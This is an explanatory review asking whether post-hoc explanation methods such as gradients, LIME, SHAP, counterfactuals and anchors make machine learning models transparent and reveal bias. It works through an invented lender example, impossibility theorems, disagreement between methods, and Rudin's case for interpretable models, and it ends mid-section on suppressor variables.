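# Do post-hoc explanations make machine learning models transparent and reveal their bias? The evidence

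## What post-hoc explanations are and what they are said to do

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Lenders, universities and employers use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a place or an interview. Post-hoc methods are currently the most prominent way for the people affected to get a reason, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). The procedure probes the model without changing it, often by running it on altered copies of an input. It returns something short enough to read, such as a number for each input feature (a feature attribution) or a slightly different input with the opposite outcome. Feature attributions were the most common choice in a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners reported in *Position* (Moshkovitz,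 Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), where 70.6% had used one.

### Opaque models and interpretable models

A trained model is a function that turns numbers into a prediction. If the function is a weighted sum of five inputs, anyone can read the weights and work out a prediction on paper. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step after each. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the leading networks of the time had more than ten million parameters. Their own toy network, which predicted law students' grades from three inputs, had 941 weights. An engineer who has the model can print out every weight, but there are too many to make sense of, and the effect of each depends on the others. Companies may also keep a model secret.

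An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly, as with a short list of rules. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people mean by this kind of transparency: that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability), that each part has a plain meaning (decomposability), and that theory guarantees how the training algorithm behaves (algorithmic transparency). No family of models has these properties automatically. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even the weights of a linear model can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or weak immunity.

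An interpretable model is its own explanation. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can disagree with it. Agreement between the two is usually called faithfulness. The advantage of a post-hoc explanation is that the user can keep using the most accurate model available. Lipton compares this to how people explain their decisions after the fact, perhaps through a different process from the one that led to the decision.

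### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers a single output, such as why a lender's model refused one applicant, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as what raises or lowers the score across all applicants. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note that a feature can matter a great deal overall and hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse. To explain the whole model, they show the user a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the important features with little repetition.

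### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

An invented lender makes the methods easier to compare. Its model computes a score of 50 + income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves anyone who scores 65 or more. One applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so her score is 50 + 30 − 30 = 50 and the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £8,000, and income and debt are independent in this population. The model is already interpretable, so readers can check each method's output against it.

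The simplest feature attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input being explained. Here the slopes are +1 for income and −3 for debt, so another £1,000 of income adds one point and another £1,000 of debt subtracts three.

For images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a picture, the saliency map. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to the score of a class such as "dog". A deep network's score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ and image $I$ is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

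$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network gives $w$. For a colour image, the map shows the largest absolute slope among the colour channels at each pixel. The bright pixels are where a small change would move the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. But the approximation holds only near $I_0$, and Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

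LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without access to the model's internals. It explains how a model $f$ classified a document $x$ as follows.

1. Write the document as a list of the words present in it.
2. Make several thousand variants $z$ by deleting words at random, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
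4. Fit a linear model $g$ that uses at most $K$ words, choosing its coefficients to make $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$ small, where $z'$ records which words the variant kept.

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. For images, the procedure greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no choice of patches can express that rule, and if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a linear fit may not be faithful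 there.

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the features, and they divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. With $M$ features in the full set $F$, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

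$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The attribution for feature $i$ is the change in the expected output when that feature is fixed, averaged over every possible order of fixing the features one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions. The attributed values must add up to the prediction (local accuracy). An absent feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attributed value must not fall (consistency). The attribution is unique only once the analyst has chosen how to treat absent features. The analyst can fill them in from the whole population, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already fixed. The two methods give the same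 values if the features are independent, but not if they are correlated.

For the refused applicant the formula needs four numbers.

| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 + 40 − 24 = 66 |
| Income | 50 + 30 − 24 = 56 |
| Debt | 50 + 40 − 30 = 60 |
| Income and debt | 50 + 30 − 30 = 50 |

Two features can come in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half. The expected score drops from 66 to 56 if income comes first and from 60 to 50 if it comes second. Both changes are −10, so the SHAP value of income is −10. Debt takes the score from 66 to 60 or from 56 to 50, so its SHAP value is −6. Together, the two values account for the full drop from 66 to 50. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent features, in which the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. This gives the same values,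 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 for income and −3 × (10 − 8) = −6 for debt. If each pound of debt lowered the score more at low incomes, the two orders would give different changes and SHAP would average them.

The gradient ranked debt first because it measures the effect of a small change from the applicant's current values. SHAP ranks income first because it measures how far each of her values moves her score from the average. Both rankings are correct about the model. If she earned the average £40,000, she would score 60 and the lender would still refuse her, so it would be a mistake to read "income: −10" as advice.

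The number of sets $S$ doubles with every added feature, so 30 features give more than a billion sets. Software therefore estimates SHAP values, either by sampling or with Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's version of the LIME regression, with weights chosen to reproduce the Shapley formula.

### Counterfactuals and anchors

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different output. For the refused applicant one such statement is: with an income of £45,000, the lender would have approved the loan (50 + 45 − 30 = 65). Wachter and colleagues use the same two incomes in the example that opens their account. To find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$ they hold the model fixed and minimise

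$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is a distance. They raise $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

A debt of £5,000 would also have brought the applicant to 65. Which change is "nearest" depends on $d$. In pounds, the debt change is smaller, £5,000 against £15,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest as a first choice dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies, and adding the results. If this deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for debt, the income change has length 1.5 and the debt change has length 2, so the applicant hears about her income instead. In practice the search is also heuristic, so it may miss the nearest change. Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest, from weak ones, which only need to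 have a different label.

An anchor is a rule that, when met, almost always keeps a model's output the same, even if other features change. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, proposed anchors because a LIME explanation does not show how far from the input it still applies. In their example, a complex model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the anchor is "education no higher than high school". The model almost always predicts a lower salary for people who meet this condition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such rules local "sufficient" conditions.

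An anchor has a precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output, and a coverage, which is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. For the refused applicant, "income at most £30,000 and debt of at least £10,000" has perfect precision. So does "income at most £30,000 and debt above £5,000", which is the better anchor because it covers more people. *MAnchors* (2025) states the formal objective as finding the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach a set precision with high probability.

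### Concepts and training examples

Sometimes an analyst wants to ask about a concept that is not an input feature, such as stripes or the gender of a person in a photograph. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") for this. The analyst collects example images of the concept (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random images, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.

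The analyst then tests, for each image of a class such as "zebra", whether a small push of the activations along $v_C$ raises the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which it does, so it is a global explanation of the class. Random images also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and they tested concepts of gender and race in the same way. TCAV can test only concepts that the analyst has thought of beforehand.

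Influence functions lead back from a prediction to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the loss on one test input, a measure of the model's error there, would change if a given training example had been missing. Retraining without each example in turn would settle it, at a prohibitive cost. They instead calculate what happens when training example $z$ gets slightly more weight:

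$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing one of $n$ examples is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so multiplying by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of leaving it out. The user then ranks the training examples by this number. In the version of the score used in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive value means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without this example. Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence in turn and retraining the model. The actual effects closely matched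 the estimates. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, but Koh and Liang argue that the estimates are still useful for such networks.

### The two promises

Advocates say that post-hoc explanations show people how a model works (transparency) and when it relies on something it should not (bias detection).

The founding papers describe transparency in terms of trust. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who is shown a prediction of flu along with the symptoms that count for and against it, and is then "much better positioned to make a decision". Lundberg and Lee write that being able to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust" and "supports understanding of the process being modeled". This last claim goes considerably further than the doctor example, because that process is the disease or the loan repayment itself,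 and an explanation could be right about the model but wrong about the disease.

On bias detection, Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. They argue that this fault would be very hard to find from the predictions and raw data, but much easier to find if an explanation listed the ID among the reasons for a prediction. Günther and colleagues, who are critical of post-hoc explanations, list detecting discrimination as one of the uses others have proposed for them.

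Wachter and colleagues were more guarded about their own method. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of it. In one example, they used a network that predicted law-school grades and asked what would give each of five students an average predicted grade. The counterfactuals for the two black students raised their entrance-exam scores and changed their race to white, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. Someone who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would have found no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be the better tool for uncovering systematic bias.

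### Three meanings of bias

People use "bias" to mean at least three different faults. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey for practitioners, lists spurious patterns and unfair penalties for groups as separate concerns.

Unequal treatment means that a model's decisions or errors differ between groups, such as women and men. Lipton gives the example of software that courts use to predict reoffending, where high accuracy gives little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race.

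A model relies on a spurious signal when it uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. After seeing explanations, the number of students who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The same students answered both times, there was no comparison group, and highlighting a patch of snow makes this particular fault very easy to see.

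A model makes a systematic error when it is wrong in the same direction for a whole kind of case. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, so it is not a spurious signal as the snow was.

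Some of these faults are easier to see in an explanation than others. The explanation of a single photograph can show that the model relied on snow. An explanation can also show a negative number beside "asthma", but the reader needs some medical knowledge to see that anything is wrong. You can't see unequal treatment of groups from one person's explanation, because you have to compare the groups. For example, the invented lender's model uses only income and debt. If one group earns less on average and owes the same, the lender will refuse its members more often, yet any applicant with £30,000 of income and £10,000 of debt gets the same explanation, −10 and −6, whichever group she belongs to.

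## Whether an explanation tells you how the model behaves

Readers can check the invented lender's explanations because they know its formula. A real applicant doesn't, so she has to infer the model's behavior from the explanation. She may want to know what the model would do if she earned a little more, or whether it would refuse someone similar. One way to judge whether an explanation makes a model transparent is by how much it narrows down the answers to such questions.

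### Information beyond the prediction

Günther and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of all the models that the recipient thinks possible, such as all decision trees. Once she learns the prediction for an input $x_0$, she can cross out every model that would have given a different one. Once she has the explanation too, she can cross out every remaining model that would have received a different explanation. If $f$ is the actual model and $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ its explanation, this leaves

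$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$
$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Now draw $n$ other applicants at random and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough $n$, there is a positive probability that it shortens this list:

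$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

Here $S$ is the random sample and $|_S$ means that only the outputs on the sample count.

An explanation can rule out a few models without revealing anything about how the model treats people other than the applicant. A decision tree's output is constant inside each of its boxes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A reported gradient of zero rules out trees with a boundary running exactly through the applicant's values. But for each excluded tree, there is another, consistent with the reported gradient, that gives everyone else in the sample the same scores as the excluded tree.

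How much an explanation tells the recipient about the model also depends on what she already knows. If she knows only that the model is linear, the score and the gradient together determine it completely, but the gradient gives her no new information if she already knows the model's slopes.

### Results for each method

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant her score of 50 and the gradient, +1 for income and −3 for debt. Let $t$ be a change in her income in thousands of pounds. In the lender's actual model, her score becomes $50 + t$. In a rival model, it becomes $50 + t - 2t^3$. Both models give her 50 today, with a slope of +1 for income, so they produce the same explanation. But a pay rise of £1,000 takes her to 51 in the actual model and 49 in the rival, while a pay cut of £1,000 takes her to 49 and 51 respectively. If the rival's last term is $2t^3/\varepsilon^2$ instead of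 $2t^3$, the same reversal happens at a change of $\varepsilon$ thousand pounds, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The proof by Günther and colleagues uses this freedom. It starts with any model that gives the applicant her score, and any finite sample of other people. It then changes the model only in a region around the applicant that contains none of them, so that the slope at her values matches the reported gradient. The other people's scores stay the same, so the gradient doesn't rule out any combination of scores for them. The proof works if the model may be any differentiable function, even one whose slopes have a known limit, but it fails if the slopes can't change quickly. For example, if the lender could guarantee that the income slope changes by at most 0.1 for every £1,000, a pay rise of £1,000 would have to add at least 0.95 points.

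A model can evade SHAP values even though they depend on its output far away from the applicant. They depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her, such as an income of exactly £30,000. A deep enough decision tree can draw a tiny box around each of the other people in a sample and give each box any score, without changing her SHAP values. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that exact matches have probability zero. It doesn't cover yes-or-no features, where many applicants share the same value.

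The result for SHAP holds even for generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of any depth. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model exactly. An applicant can therefore learn exactly what her £30,000 contributed and still have no guarantee about what £31,000 would contribute.

A counterfactual normally establishes the model's output for only one input. If the lender says that it would approve the applicant at an income of £50,000, it could still refuse her at £51,000. Suppose the lender adds that her score at £50,000 would be 70 and that a £1,000 change in income never changes a score by more than 2 points. Since the threshold is 65, she would then be approved at any income within £2,500 of £50,000. An anchor with a precision below 100% has a similar weakness, because the exceptions could lie anywhere in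 the region it describes.

Counterfactuals and anchors stay informative even for very complex models. If a counterfactual is the nearest one to an applicant, everyone closer to her than the counterfactual gets the same decision as she does, though a heuristic search cannot guarantee finding the nearest. If an anchor has perfect precision, the model makes the same decision everywhere in the anchor's region.

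| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be any of these | Informative if the model must be one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; polynomials | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
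| Anchor, precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions of limited slope, if the score is given too |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

Günther and colleagues show that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, if their regions don't overlap), because a flexible enough model can satisfy each one through changes in a tiny region.

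The definition is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks that trained models are usually smooth has some reason to trust the gradient nearby, but that doesn't make the explanation informative under this definition. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability reasoning to future work, and they still consider local explanations useful for debugging and exploring data. The definition is also lenient in one respect, since an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region. They describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their theorems cover only tabular data.

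### Attributions and random guessing

Users often want to know, for example, whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The user looks at a feature's attribution and chooses between two claims about the model near the input, for example "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". The test's specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the claim. The theorem states that

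$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained. The theorem also requires that the set of possible models include certain simple piecewise linear functions, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size, and that the baseline include inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

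The lender example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose income contributes to the score through a separate function $h$. By linearity, the attribution for income depends only on $h$. By completeness, it equals $h(30)$ minus the average of $h$ over the baseline. This formula doesn't include the slope of $h$ at £30,000, so $h$ could rise or fall there and still give a difference of −10 if its values at distant incomes were adjusted. The refused applicant's SHAP value of −10 for income therefore doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help or hurt her.

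A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that raising the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. But people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted near-zero Shapley values as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the outcome they measured.

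A worst-case theorem can be true even if the bad cases are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered how often an attribution's sign is misleading. They took the curves $ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a normal distribution and explained the output at $x = 1$. For a certain range of baselines, any complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test inputs per dataset. To find out what a network really did, they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to tell whether raising the feature raised the output, and another was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages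 gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image test treated every pixel as a separate feature, and few users want to know the effect of one pixel. The tabular results are harder to dismiss because these networks were trained in the ordinary way and not designed to mislead.

The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, all the methods tested recover its behaviour. The gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, although how small depends on the model, as the lender's rival showed. The user can also run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%,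 with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, but the user gets an answer with a known error rate.

Attributing the output to groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

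### When explanation methods disagree

People who use explanation methods often try several on the same prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreement between methods. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

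Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. The first four apply to the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions. The last column below compares the gradient (+1 for income, −3 for debt) with the SHAP values (−10 for income, −6 for debt) for the refused applicant, with $k = 2$.

| Measure | What it records | Gradient and SHAP for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both lists contain | 1 |
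| Rank agreement | Share that both lists put in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 0 |

Both explanations are correct, and the model is a simple weighted sum, yet they disagree on almost every measure.

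In the main experiment, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, had rated each defendant as high or low risk. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this means little when the measure compares the top five of seven features, since any two such lists share at least three. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, the results depended heavily on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had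 a rank correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient × input (each slope multiplied by the feature's value) only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Only 14 people answered about their everyday work, and 12 of them (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution.

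Much of the disagreement arises because the methods describe the model's behaviour over different sets of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods all approximate the model by a linear function, but over different regions around the input and with different measures of error. The gradient and SmoothGrad use small shifts around the input, while Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients use copies of the input scaled down towards zero. This fits Krishna and colleagues' results on the defendants' data, where the methods within each pair agreed strongly and mostly disagreed with the other pair. Han and colleagues also proved that if the model is not itself linear, an explanation that fits well in one region must fit badly in another. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first choosing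 the region.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among methods that hide or replace features to two choices: how to credit features that act together, and whether a feature also gets credit for what it reveals about correlated features. To illustrate the first, suppose a model contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For an input with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, a method that considers $x_1$ on its own gives it 0, because the effects for the two values of $x_2$ cancel. A method that removes $x_1$ while keeping everything else gives it 3, and SHAP splits the term and gives it 1.5. *GRANITE* proposes dividing the data into regions where these choices matter less. In the example, all three methods agree once the data are split by $x_2$.

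*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the baseline among five choices that determine an attribution and that studies should report. Suppose a model multiplies two features that both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP attributes 0.5 to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both results are correct for their baselines.

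Disagreement between two methods is a fault when both are supposed to estimate the same quantity, because at least one must be wrong. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested explanation methods on additive models, where each feature's true contribution is known. SHAP came closest to the true contributions on every real dataset, often by several orders of magnitude, while LIME's explanations were generally poor. Random sampling can also make methods differ, but Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to make this an unlikely cause of their results.

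Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train models so that explanation methods disagree less, and let the developer control by how much. This spares users from contradictory reports, but agreement is weak evidence that either method is informative. Two complete and linear attributions can match exactly without showing whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

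### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

If explanations of complex models are this unreliable, an obvious response is to avoid such models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for doing so. Her argument can be put as follows:

Premise 1: For structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones.

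Premise 2: A post-hoc explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.

Premise 3: Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions may use different features or leave out too much to be of use.

Premise 4: In high-stakes decisions, the cost of a flawed or overly complicated model outweighs the extra work of building an interpretable one.

Conclusion: High-stakes decisions should not rely on a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

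Rudin supports premise 1 with a three-rule model. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Rudin herself says that experts designed it and that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Her better evidence comes from other studies of reoffending, in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods were about equally accurate, and from a 2018 credit-scoring competition, in which an additive model performed as well as the black boxes.

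Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. Many different models can often fit a finite dataset with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. But she presents this as a theory that may not hold, and even if a simple model exists, it could still be hard to find.

Premise 2 treats an explanation as a copy of the whole model. This is true of some methods, but a SHAP value or a counterfactual is a much narrower claim, which can be perfectly true. The lender's −10 for income, for example, doesn't approximate anything. Günther and colleagues prove a better version of Rudin's premise, which is that an explanation can be exactly right and still reveal nothing certain about how the model treats other inputs.

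Rudin illustrates premise 3 with two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One map shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look almost the same. The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. She also imagines a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history alone. Because both are correlated with race in her data, a rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, but it would misdescribe how the model makes them.

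The strongest support for premise 4 is practical. A judge may know something about a crime that is not in the database. If the model is a short list of rules, the judge can see whether it already includes that information. A black box with an explanation leaves two models to check for faults. Rudin proposes banning black boxes by law for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well, or at least requiring reports on how well interpretable models perform.

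One reply is that such models are not available for every task. Rudin limits her main claim to structured data and accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images. For images, she suggests a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, for example a bird's head with a typical head of that species. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see which parts were matched, but the measure of similarity is learned, so it may remain unclear why two heads are rated as alike. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models can take considerable computing time and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack staff who can build them.

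People can also misread simple models. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination changed sign depending on the other inputs. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. In a statistics blog post about a talk by von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman notes that additive models lose their readability as they include more interactions between features. Thirty features have 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples.

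A model can also fall between a readable model and an unrestricted black box. A person may be unable to read a network's weights but still have a proven limit on how fast its gradient can change. The gradient would then be informative under Günther and colleagues' definition, provided that the recipient receives the limit along with the explanation.

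## Whether a highlighted feature is statistically related to the outcome

Lundberg and Lee wrote that interpreting a model's output helps people understand the process it models. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a disease, and an explanation assigns a large number to the patient's age. A doctor will probably conclude that the disease is more common, or less common, at that age. But the explanation can describe the model correctly even if the disease is equally common at every age.

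### Suppressor variables

A feature is statistically relevant if it is associated with the outcome in the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this into a requirement for feature attributions, which they call the statistical association property. A method has the property if every feature with a non-zero attribution is associated with the outcome:

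$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the attribution for feature $X_j$, $Y$ is the outcome, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The requirement is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, because a method that gave every feature an attribution of zero would meet it.

Doctors compare attributions with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust a model, and scientists look in them for new associations. Both uses assume that a highlighted feature is associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that popular methods systematically violate this assumption because they also highlight suppressor variables. These variables are unrelated to the outcome but improve the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

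Their medical example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Usual blood pressure does depend on age. If it is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 70 (the numbers are invented), a reading of 140 is high for the younger patient and ordinary for the older one. A good model corrects for this, so at any given reading it gives older patients a lower risk. An attribution method will then list the older patient's age as a reason for her low risk, although people her age get the disease as often as anyone else.

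Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a similar case. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, and the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

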